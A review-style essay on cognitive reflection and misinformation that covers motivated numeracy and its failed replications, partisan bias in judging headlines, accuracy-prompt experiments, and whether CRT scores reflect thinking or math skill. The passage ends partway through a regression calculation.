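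*Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) tested how deliberation affects people's ratings of arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Each argument was a paragraph long, and many cited scientific studies. Some participants had 28 seconds to read and rate an argument while remembering a pattern of dots, and others could take their time. Deliberation had no clear effect on ratings of the arguments for human-caused climate change. It did raise or lower ratings of the arguments against it, depending on what participants already believed.

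When they could deliberate, people who accepted human-caused climate change agreed about 8 points less with arguments against it, while people who denied it agreed 10 to 13 points more. Deliberation still moved the average judgment toward the scientific consensus because only about 15% of participants were deniers. Bago and colleagues also found that deliberation strengthened the influence of existing beliefs most when an argument was unfamiliar. More thought seems to have helped people compare a new argument with what they already believed, which led them toward the truth only if those beliefs were accurate.

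## Does reasoning serve truth or one's own side?

Reflective people judge news more accurately than others, even when the news suits their own side. But they may also give their side slightly more benefit of the doubt than less reflective people do. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about which finding better describes political reasoning. The two are compatible, though the evidence for the second is much weaker.

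### Two accounts of political error

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that people use reasoning to protect their standing in the groups they belong to. An ordinary person's beliefs about climate change have practically no effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases change so little. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust, and possibly economic opportunities. So each person has an interest in believing what their group believes, even if a society where everyone does this responds badly to real dangers.

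Kahan and colleagues think very few factual questions become signs of loyalty to a political group. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example, so good reasoners get closer to the truth on that question. When a question does become a sign of loyalty, good reasoners have as much reason as anyone to side with their group, and they are better at finding evidence for its position. The two sides should therefore disagree more among good reasoners than among poor ones.

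Survey results fit this prediction. *Pro-Science Beliefs* recounts that reflective liberals are more likely than other liberals to believe in the risks of climate change, while reflective conservatives are less likely than other conservatives to believe in them. Researchers have found similar patterns in views on stem cell research, the big bang and evolution.

Pennycook and Rand instead hold that people believe political falsehoods mainly because they think too little. On their account, first impressions may well be partisan, but further thought usually improves them. Their best evidence is that reflective people tended to believe fewer false headlines, even ones that favored their own party, and that in their experiment with Bago, time to think improved people's judgments without making those judgments detectably more partisan.

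The surveys don't refute this view, because they measure opinions people formed over years. A reflective conservative may have read a lot of skeptical commentary on climate science and reasoned sensibly from it. To separate motive from differences in what people have heard, researchers need evidence that is new to everyone and has one correct interpretation, so Kahan and colleagues invented some.

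### The motivated numeracy experiment

Their 1,111 American participants took a test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Its nine problems included the three from the original CRT. Each participant also read about one imaginary study. In one version, researchers had compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that didn't, and counted the cities in each group where crime rose or fell over the next year. Yu and Opfer (2024) give the numbers in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Participants did not see the last column.

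| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one, so the ban was associated with less crime. The quick answer is the opposite, because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and it rose in only 107 cities without a ban. But the study included more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

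Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the ban was linked to more crime, although the quick answer was that it was linked to less. The rest saw versions about a cream for skin rashes.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Numerate people did much better than others when it concerned skin cream, whatever their politics, but when it concerned guns they did clearly better only if the correct answer suited their side. The next table compares people who solved seven numeracy problems with people who solved three. It shows how much more likely the first group was to interpret the gun data correctly, in percentage points with margins of error.

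| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Kahan and colleagues found that partisans were more likely to interpret data correctly when it favored their side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. They call the larger gap among more numerate people "motivated numeracy".

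They explain this by saying that people check an answer when they dislike it. A conservative who looks at the city table immediately gets the impression that gun bans raise crime, likes that answer and stops. A liberal dislikes it and looks again, but only a numerate liberal is likely to work out why it is wrong. When the headings are swapped, numerate conservatives look again and find the mistake.

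This is plausible, but Kahan and colleagues inferred the checking from people's answers rather than observing it. They estimated that numeracy widened the gap by 20 points, but with a margin of error of 16 points. Numeracy also didn't make either side worse at reading the data. All four estimates of its effect in the table are positive, averaging about 17 points, so more numerate people were more accurate overall even in the experiment that best supports Kahan's view.

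### Does the result hold up?

The finding that people with greater numerical ability show more politically motivated reasoning has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

One early failure to replicate the effect was *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Ballarini and Sloman (2017). They found that people interpreted data in line with their politics, but not that more numerate people did so more. Kahan objected that the study was not a fair test. In a letter that appeared in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complained that Ballarini and Sloman had privately conceded this to him, but their paper still said they had "failed to replicate" the effect.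 The original team also argued that studies like this one used small convenience samples of volunteers, who may differ from typical Americans. Sample size was a reasonable worry, because it takes many more people to show that numeracy changes the effect of politics than to show that politics has an effect.

Later studies were larger. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). According to Yu and Opfer, the replication had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numerate people to be more polarized, though Stagnaro and colleagues classify its results as mixed.

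Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the test on terms that one of the original researchers had accepted. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel representative of the US population. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, so partisanship did affect how they read the data. But numeracy helped them almost equally whether the answer suited them or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110).

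On gun control, the pattern was reversed. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, although this contrast could be due to chance. Only the taxation table gave a result similar to the original, and that result was not statistically significant. Some of the confidence intervals in the paper don't match the estimates beside them, which makes it hard to say how small an effect the study could have detected.

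The effect of politics itself also varies by topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a similar experiment in which 1,114 people interpreted data about subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, whichever conclusion the data supported.

People may rely on their politics partly because the table is hard to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered once, then saw the same table again with some help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the ideological bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

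This fits Pennycook and Rand's view fairly well. People determined to reach a welcome conclusion could still have given the wrong answer even when shown the percentages. Most of the bias seems to have come from people who couldn't or wouldn't do the calculation and relied on what they already believed.

### Motive or prior belief?

Even the 9-point effect of politics may not come from a wish to defend one's side. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that people on different sides also start with different factual beliefs, which can produce the same results. Stagnaro and colleagues explain that people who reason well might rely more on their prior beliefs about a topic, rather than on their political identity.

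To see how this could happen, suppose Anna and Ben come across a source they know nothing about. Both think there is a 50% chance that it is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that its reports are no better than coin flips. The source reports that a claim, X, is true. Anna already thought X was 80% likely, while Ben thought 20%. Neither cares whether X is true.

How much should they trust the source now? By Anna's beliefs, a reliable source had a 0.8 × 0.9 chance of correctly reporting X and a 0.2 × 0.1 chance of reporting it by mistake, or 0.74 in total. For Ben, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. An unreliable source had a 0.5 chance of reporting X in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives the chance that the source is reliable:

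Anna: (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

Ben: (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.34

The report raises Anna's confidence in X from 80% to 90% and Ben's from 20% to 37%, so both have learned from it. But an observer who knew only that Anna's party likes X and Ben's doesn't would probably conclude that both were biased.

Careful thought could widen such a gap even when nobody is motivated to favor a side. A careless reader who never considers what the report implies about its source leaves the source's reliability at 50%, whatever they believe about X. Anna and Ben do consider it, and their estimates end up about 25 points apart.

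Reading a table is a little different, because the reader has to work out what the data show rather than decide whether to trust them. But people who are unsure of their arithmetic can treat it much like an unreliable source and recheck it when it gives a result they find unlikely.

Yu and Opfer tested this idea with 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk. They asked participants beforehand whether they expected gun control to raise or lower crime, or a new skin cream to make rashes better or worse. Numeracy didn't reliably increase the effect of political outlook, but it did increase the effect of these expectations, even for skin cream, which has nothing to do with political identity.

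We would expect this result if able reasoners rely more on prior beliefs, but it is shaky. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and participants were right only about half the time. On the skin cream problem, participants also did better when the data contradicted their expectations (61% right) than when the data confirmed them (37%), which neither motive nor prior belief would explain.

Stagnaro and colleagues also adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. Political fit still made a difference of 8.1 points, only slightly less than before, which suggests that something other than prior belief is involved. However, survey questions measure beliefs only roughly, so some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs the survey missed.

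People seem to judge political sources in a partly Bayesian way. In *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, a mathematical model of this kind predicted well how participants' judgments would shift. It also correctly predicted that a source is more persuasive when its claim conflicts with its own political leaning.

*Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* suggests that Americans who still thought the 2020 election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another were acting rationally, given their strongly skewed starting beliefs. That may be right, but if strong enough prior beliefs make any amount of stubbornness rational, then stubbornness is no evidence about motive either way. Earlier motivated reasoning could also have produced the starting beliefs.

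### Partisan bias in judgments of news

Headline studies offer another test. A partisan reader may be able to tell true headlines from false ones and still demand less evidence for the ones they like. In signal detection terms, this reader has a lower threshold for accepting concordant headlines, which favor their side, than discordant ones. The difference between the two thresholds measures their partisan bias, or myside bias. If Kahan is right, the difference should be larger among analytic thinkers, a pattern researchers call motivated reflection.

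Early results on motivated reflection conflicted. Batailler, Gawronski and colleagues found that analytic thinkers had better discernment and that people more readily accepted headlines that suited their politics. They found no motivated reflection, as Sultan and colleagues note in their 2022 study of time pressure, but Sultan and colleagues did find some among participants with unlimited time.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgments. This let them fit a single signal detection model to all the judgments instead of averaging published results. The table gives their main estimates. A positive number in the last column means a greater tendency to call headlines true.

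| | Effect on discernment | Effect on calling headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking (CRT) | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Political fit | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.29 |
| Change in the effect of political fit with analytic thinking | 0.04 (could be zero) | 0.16 |

Analytic thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were more suspicious of headlines overall, but their judgments also depended more on whether a headline suited their political side.

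The 0.16 estimate is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.24, but Sultan and colleagues recommend caution because it is small. They add that a small effect could explain why small studies missed it, but not why some large ones did. They also acknowledge that headlines that suit a reader's politics may be more familiar. Familiarity had a very large effect (1.03) on whether people called a headline true in the six experiments that measured it. If reflective partisans follow their own side's news more closely, familiarity might account for some of the motivated reflection too.

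The effect of political fit did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans. Guay and Johnston (2022), whose study Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, also found little evidence that one side is more prone to motivated reasoning.

Outside the United States, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, asked 1,353 people to judge fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians. The statements did not come with the name of a news outlet, which many headlines in these experiments include and which can reveal whether a story is fake. How well a statement fit a person's politics strongly affected belief (0.663), but CRT scores were not reliably associated with partisan bias.

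CRT scores had no reliable association with discernment either. This is arguably the more worrying result, because politicians' statements are closer to ordinary persuasion than fabricated headlines are. But Perez Santangelo and Solovey adjusted for numeracy, which may have removed some of the advantage that high CRT scorers usually show.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports two studies, one of political claims and one of claims about COVID-19 vaccines. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection or actively open-minded thinking had better discernment in both studies, but none of the 15 traits measured was robustly associated with myside bias. The result for actively open-minded thinking is disappointing because psychologists originally conceived of it as a way to counter myside bias.

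The researchers had also chosen some traits because they should correlate with motivated reasoning, such as a strong need to belong, and others because they should correlate with weaker prior beliefs, such as intellectual humility. Neither kind reliably predicted myside bias, so the results don't favor either explanation. But the first study aimed for only 250 participants and could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1.

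Partisan bias may still cause more errors than lack of reflection. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) found that myside bias predicted belief in misinformation better than cognitive reflection did. This finding would fit the other results even if reflection had no effect on partisan bias, since partisanship can cause many errors among both reflective and unreflective people.

Such comparisons depend on which headlines the researchers use. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) started with a set in which 54 of the 70 false items favored Republicans. A Republican who accepted everything that suited their party would do much worse on these items than an equally biased Democrat. Dobbs and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with a balanced set of 64 items.

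### How better discernment can come with more bias

It may seem odd that the same people could be both more accurate and more partisan, but the signal detection model allows it. Imagine an unreflective reader with a d′ of 1.0, whose threshold is 0.1 below the midpoint for concordant headlines and 0.1 above it for discordant ones. A reflective reader has a d′ of 1.6 and thresholds 0.2 below and 0.2 above the midpoint, and is therefore twice as biased. The model implies that they accept these shares of headlines:

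| | Concordant, true | Concordant, false | Discordant, true | Discordant, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreflective reader | 73% | 34% | 66% | 27% |
| Reflective reader | 84% | 27% | 73% | 16% |

The reflective reader is more accurate in every column, even on false headlines that favor their own side. But whether a headline favors their side changes their chance of accepting it by nearly 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for the unreflective reader.

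Reflection makes people accept more false concordant headlines only if it lowers their threshold for concordant headlines by more than half the gain in d′. This follows from the formulas for d′ and c, which together give z(FA) = −d′/2 − c, where FA is the share of false headlines a reader accepts. In the example, d′ rises by 0.6 and the threshold drops by only 0.1, so readers accept fewer false concordant headlines.

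Pennycook and Rand's finding that reflective people believed fewer concordant falsehoods shows that any increase in bias was too small to outweigh their better discernment, but not that bias stayed the same. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* sets an even stricter test for motivated reasoning, which requires analytic thinkers to be worse than others at judging content that doesn't fit their beliefs. The reflective reader in the example would not count as a motivated reasoner under this test, despite being the more partisan of the two.

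Lack of thought therefore explains well why some people believe more false headlines than others, whichever side the headlines favor. It doesn't explain why reflective people also judge news less critically when it suits them. Loyalty to a group could explain this, but so could prior beliefs or familiarity. Kahan's most distinctive prediction, that greater reasoning ability makes partisanship worse, has mostly failed in studies using tables of data and has only modest support in studies using headlines.

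If the modest effect is real, the knowledge that improves discernment may also increase bias. To notice that a story about a politician is implausible, readers must compare it with what they already believe about that politician, and reflective readers presumably do this more often. The comparison helps them reject fabricated stories about either side, but it could also make them doubt a true story in which an opponent behaves unusually well. Similarly, Bago and colleagues found that people judged arguments against human-caused climate change more by their existing beliefs when they had time to deliberate.

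## Do reminders to think about accuracy work?

A brief reminder to consider accuracy makes people slightly less willing to share false headlines. The effect is usually a few points on a 100-point scale, and no experiment has shown that a single reminder works for more than a day. Accuracy reminders are mainly meant to change what people think about, so these experiments provide less evidence about deliberation than those using deadlines or instructions to reason, which change how much people think.

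### Why people share what they wouldn't call true

In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19 (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, 2020). They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing it. Accuracy judgments differed by 0.66 standard deviations between true and false headlines, but willingness to share differed by only 0.12. About a third more people were willing to share a false headline than thought it was accurate.

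Pennycook and colleagues favor the inattention account of why people share false stories, which holds that most people would rather not share falsehoods and can often recognize them, but don't consider accuracy when they decide what to share. On Facebook, news appears among family photos, cat videos and counts of likes, and little of this prompts people to ask whether a story is true. Party loyalty is unlikely to be the main distraction, because few of the COVID-19 headlines were political. A different explanation is that some people may enjoy spreading stories they know are false.

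Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express the account as an equation for U, the benefit a person expects from sharing an item x:

U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F(x) is how false or misleading the item is, and each C(x) is some other quality, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. The β terms are preferences, so β₁ is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods. Each a term is 1 if the person is attending to that quality and 0 if not, and people can attend to only a few qualities at once. The higher U is, the more likely the person is to share the item.

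Suppose a false story is funny and flatters the reader's party. The reader's dislike of sharing falsehoods has a weight of 3, party 2 and humor 1, and the reader can consider only two of these at a time. If they consider party and humor, U is 2 + 1 = 3 and they will probably share the story. If they consider accuracy and party, U is −3 + 2 = −1 and they probably won't. A reminder about accuracy can therefore stop them from sharing it without changing their preferences. But if they believe the story, F is zero as far as they can tell, so U is positive whichever two they consider and the reminder won't stop them.

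When researchers fitted this model to experimental data, the average participant disliked sharing false news at least as much as they liked sharing news that suited their politics, but often failed to consider accuracy. Asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were, instead of how accurate, did not make their sharing more discerning. Prompts also had no detectable effect on how important people said accuracy was to them. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the great majority of people already say accuracy is important, leaving little room for an increase.

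### How large is the effect?

The simplest accuracy prompt is a single question. Pennycook and colleagues tested one in their second experiment, with 856 people. They asked a randomly chosen group to judge the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19, supposedly as part of a pretest. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share the 30 headlines about the disease. Because the question seemed unrelated to the sharing task, participants were unlikely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

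The main outcome was sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones. The prompt raised it by 3.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Discernment was 2.8 times higher in the group that received the prompt, but this ratio is large because people who received no prompt were barely more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Together, the figures imply that discernment rose from about 2 points to about 6.

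*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the experiment with a different survey panel and some newer headlines. It found no clear effect among the first 701 participants. The replication project's rules then required the team to recruit more people, and among all 1,583 the effect was less than half as large as in the original experiment.

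The following year, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 relevant experiments that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, including 11 that were unpublished. Reviews often overestimate the average effect because failed experiments often go unpublished, and including unpublished experiments prevents this. However, all the data came from one research group.

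The table shows how much prompts raised sharing discernment, in points on a 100-point scale. The intervals in the first and last rows were calculated from the published test statistics. The last row includes the first row's experiment.

| | Participants | Gain in sharing discernment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues | 856 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.7 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, first round | 701 | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
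| Roozenbeek and colleagues, both rounds | 1,583 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Pennycook and Rand, 20 experiments | 26,863 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.9 |

The replication's positive result is fragile. Testing the data twice makes a false positive more likely, and Roozenbeek and colleagues did not correct for this. The simplest correction halves the usual significance threshold to 0.025. Their main result (p = 0.017) would still meet it, but the result from their alternative analysis (p = 0.026) would just miss it. Even so, the pooled analysis makes it hard to believe that prompts have no effect.

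The smaller effect may be partly due to timing. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran their study later in the pandemic, when people may have become better at recognizing false claims about COVID-19. Their control group was already more discerning than the one in the original study, so a reminder had less room to improve discernment.

They also noticed that Pennycook and colleagues had predicted people would share fewer false headlines, but the published improvement came from people being more willing to share true ones. In the replication, willingness to share false headlines fell by about 3 points, as predicted. Willingness to share true headlines also fell, by about 1.5 points, though this could be due to chance. Up to half of the drop for false headlines may therefore have come from people becoming less willing to share headlines of any kind.

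In the 20 pooled experiments, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 3.4 points, from about 34, and had no clear effect on true headlines. Pennycook and Rand think prompts had no clear effect on true headlines because many of them were ambiguous. In some of the studies, people judged only about 60% of the true headlines to be accurate. Pennycook and Rand expect that prompts would increase the sharing of headlines that are more obviously true.

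Reminders worked best on people who were already inclined to think, as measured by their CRT scores, though even people who got every CRT question wrong improved by about 3 points. Among the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks, the gain was 0.7 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

Longer and combined prompts seem to work better. Prompts that repeated the single question or added to it raised discernment by 5.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the question alone, although these figures come from different sets of experiments. Pennycook and Rand's review describes a comparison of several prompts in which asking people to judge four headlines and telling them whether each answer was right worked best, roughly doubling sharing discernment. Short tips on spotting false news also helped, but telling people that others value accuracy did little.

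Prompts also had larger effects on sets of headlines where people's sharing was least discerning without a prompt. Pennycook and Rand take this as support for the inattention account, because a reminder should help less where people are confused about what is true. However, they calculated both the starting level and the size of the effect from the same control groups. If a control group scores low by chance, its starting level will look worse and the prompt will look more effective, so some of this pattern could be an artifact.

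### Trials on social media

Survey participants only say what they would share. In a field experiment published in 2021, Pennycook, Rand and several colleagues tested actual behavior on Twitter. They used automated accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" to follow people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers had rated untrustworthy. When someone followed back, the account sent them a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a nonpolitical headline.

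Each user received the message on a randomly chosen date, so the researchers could compare people who had just received it with similar people who had not yet received it. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. Very few people replied to the message, so reading the question may have been enough.

This is important evidence because the users did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to please the researchers. But the researchers rated the trustworthiness of news outlets rather than the truth of each story, and untrustworthy outlets also publish true stories. The experiment was also too small to detect effects beyond the first day.

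Advertising makes much larger trials possible. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested advertisements with short accuracy reminders in trials of 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share it again in the hour after seeing the advertisement. This is a relative reduction, so if 1,000 of them would have shared misinformation in that hour without the advertisement, about 974 still would after seeing it. Showing Twitter users three such advertisements a day for more than a week also reduced their sharing of misinformation.

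The effect on an individual user is close to zero, but a platform could still find reminders worthwhile, because they cost little and each person who doesn't share a false story spares others from seeing it.

### How quickly the effect fades

If prompts work by directing attention, their effect should fade once attention shifts elsewhere. There is some hint of this in the eight pooled experiments that recorded the order of headlines, where prompts raised discernment by 6.5 points on the first four headlines and by 4.5 on the rest. Pennycook and Rand found no sign of further decline after that, but a survey of 20 or 30 headlines may be too short to show a slower one.

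Roozenbeek and colleagues also tested whether the effect shrank as people worked through their 30 headlines. If the decline was steady, their estimate implies a gain of roughly 2.5 points on the first headline and 0.5 on the last, but the trend was not quite statistically significant.

Pennycook and Rand don't expect a single prompt to last long. They would prefer that platforms keep drawing attention to accuracy and vary the prompts so that people don't learn to ignore them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, warns that nudges seem to become less effective the more often people see them.

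### Do prompts work across party lines and countries?

Critics have argued that accuracy prompts do little for American conservatives, who share more misinformation on average and so most need them. In the replication, Democrats improved by about 2 points and Republicans by 0.8 points. The Republican improvement could not be distinguished from zero, but the study was too small to establish a difference between the parties. In the 20 pooled experiments, prompts worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats among participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, but there was no clear party difference in the more representative samples.

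Martel, Pennycook and Rand then analyzed the data together with critics, including Sander van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel and Steve Rathje, in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). They pooled 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants in total, and analyzed the data in 70 ways, varying, for example, how they defined a Republican and whom they excluded. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. The prompts worked significantly better for Democrats in half of the analyses, including analyses of the single-headline prompt.

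Prompts therefore help Republicans on average, but probably less than they help Democrats. This difference is consistent with the inattention account, even if Republicans care just as much about accuracy. A reminder only helps people who would recognize a story as false once they considered whether it was accurate, and conservatives in these studies may have believed more of the false headlines.

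Arechar and colleagues also tested a prompt in their study of 16 countries, and it generally improved the quality of what people were willing to share. Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, reanalyzed their data and also found an improvement, though a small one. People were much worse at distinguishing true from false when a headline agreed with their attitudes, and the prompt did not reduce this problem. In the American experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, however, prompts were slightly more effective for headlines that suited the reader's politics, so it is unclear whether reminders reduce partisan bias.

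### Paying people to be right

Accuracy prompts rely on people already wanting to be accurate. Paying people for correct answers tests what happens when they want it more. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged 16 political headlines. Some participants could earn up to a dollar, and they received the full amount if they got at least 15 right.

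In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0. Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that favored the other party. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these, and paid participants 52%. Across the four experiments, payment had a smaller effect on true headlines that favored the participant's own party, and no clear effect on false headlines, whichever party they favored.

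Paying people a dollar doesn't teach them anything about politics, so if it makes them accept a true but unwelcome story, they probably already had reason to believe it and were holding it to a stricter standard. This is some of the best evidence that motives, as well as prior beliefs, contribute to partisan differences in judgments of news. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, so greater effort may explain part of the improvement.

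Paid participants might just have told the researchers what they thought fact-checkers would say. To test this, Rathje and colleagues gave another group a short text instead of money. Participants read that most people value accuracy, that sharing false content harms one's reputation, and that they would receive feedback on their answers. Acceptance of true headlines favoring the other party rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for people who were paid. But the text did not clearly improve discernment overall.

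Another experiment suggests that attention matters even when people have a motive to be accurate. Some participants could earn money for correctly predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, and then earn more for judging accuracy. They averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 11.0 for participants paid only for accuracy and 10.0 for unpaid participants. Both paid groups could earn the same amount for accuracy, so thinking about what their party would like seems to have lowered the first group's scores. Thinking about their party also made people more willing to share news that favored their own side, whether or not it was true.

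Payment reduced the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals by about half, but this figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved when they were paid, so the gap would have shrunk less if both groups had been paid.

Paying people to be accurate had little effect on what they shared. It improved sharing discernment in only the first of four experiments, and the overall improvement was just 0.10 standard deviations. People can evidently get better at judging what is true without much change in what they share.

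### From sharing to belief

Most experiments on accuracy prompts measure only sharing. A practical reason is that asking people whether a headline is true already works as an accuracy prompt, so a study of belief would give the control group a version of the treatment with every question.

Some research does examine belief. Bryanov and Vziatysheva (2021), in *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, reviewed 26 articles and concluded that interventions promoting accuracy can affect how credible people find false news. However, that conclusion covers warnings as well as reminders, and warnings give people new information. *Combating misinformation* compared the effects of nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, tips and debunking, on belief and sharing among 33,233 Americans. A wide variety improved discernment, but all the tests used headlines.

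Someone who hears arguments for and against a claim is usually already thinking about whether it is true, so a reminder to do so may add nothing. The inattention account explains why people pass on stories they would reject if asked, but it is less useful for explaining why people come to believe a false claim after considering it carefully.

In 15 of the pooled experiments, Pennycook and Rand could compare how much prompts changed sharing of each headline with how accurate other people had judged it to be. Prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that seemed false (the correlation was 0.77). They can't do this for a falsehood that seems true, and may even encourage people to share it. Paying people for accuracy had no clear effect on belief in most of the false headlines that Rathje and colleagues used, but it significantly increased belief in one.

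The consensus statement suggests that accuracy prompts may work less well against persuasive misinformation, or for people who often mistake misinformation for fact, and that this could explain why some replications failed. Researchers have rarely tested prompts on people who have just heard a persuasive argument. The experiments with headlines give little reason to expect that a reminder would help such people, unless they already know enough to see what is wrong with the argument.

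## Is it thinking skill or knowledge that does the work?

Knowledge predicts how well people judge whether headlines are true at least as strongly as reflection does. The two are hard to separate, because people who think analytically also tend to know more, and because the usual test of reflection depends partly on math skill. But they help in different ways, since reasoning can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, while noticing that the evidence is false usually takes knowledge.

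### How much of the CRT is math?

People who score high on the CRT might judge news better because they reflect more, or just because they are good with numbers. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) used people's CRT answers to score reflection and numeric ability separately. Numeric ability explained why the test predicted better decisions, such as more patient choices about money, and reflection added nothing. *Slower is not always better* raises the possibility that people also get CRT problems wrong because they lack a rule or strategy they need, rather than because they didn't stop to think.

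Meyer and colleagues tested these explanations in an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. Two of the researchers had previously claimed that the CRT was just a math test. The team gave 4,407 people eight CRT problems and eight ordinary math problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75, so people who did well on one usually did well on the other.

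The table shows how well each test predicted four outcomes among people with the same score on the other test. Each number is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher.

| | Math test | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with numbers | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs (accepting evolution; rejecting religion, the paranormal and vague "profound" statements) | 0.17 | 0.29 |
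| Choices about delay and risk | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Reflection problems without math | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The CRT was the better predictor of every outcome except skill with numbers. This is good evidence against the conclusion of Sinayev and Peters, who had also studied choices about delay and risk.

But a low CRT score doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to think. When Meyer and colleagues told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so participants corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors. Some may not have bothered, but many probably couldn't solve the problems even when they knew their first answer was wrong.

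### Does knowledge predict discernment better?

*Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments* (Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) measured both reflection and knowledge. The researchers showed 1,341 American users of Facebook or Twitter true and false headlines about politics or COVID-19. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share the story. Everyone took a three-question CRT, a ten-question quiz on how the news media work, and two measures of digital literacy. The first asked how well they understood terms such as "phishing" and how comfortable they were with technology, and the second asked how Facebook decides which stories to show.

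People who scored one standard deviation higher on the news quiz had 0.29 standard deviations better truth discernment. The figure was 0.23 for the Facebook question, 0.22 for familiarity with technology and 0.21 for the CRT. These differences could be due to chance.

Each figure comes from a separate analysis, so they partly count the same advantage more than once. Both measures of digital literacy still predicted discernment when Sirlin and colleagues entered all four predictors together. We can estimate how news knowledge and the CRT would fare against each other from the correlation between them, which was 0.262. If b₁ and b₂ are the separate coefficients of two predictors and r is their correlation, the first predictor's coefficient in a joint analysis is (b₁ − r·b₂) / (1 − r²). This gives:

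News knowledge: (0.290 − 0.262 × 0.210) / (1 − 0.262²) = 0.25

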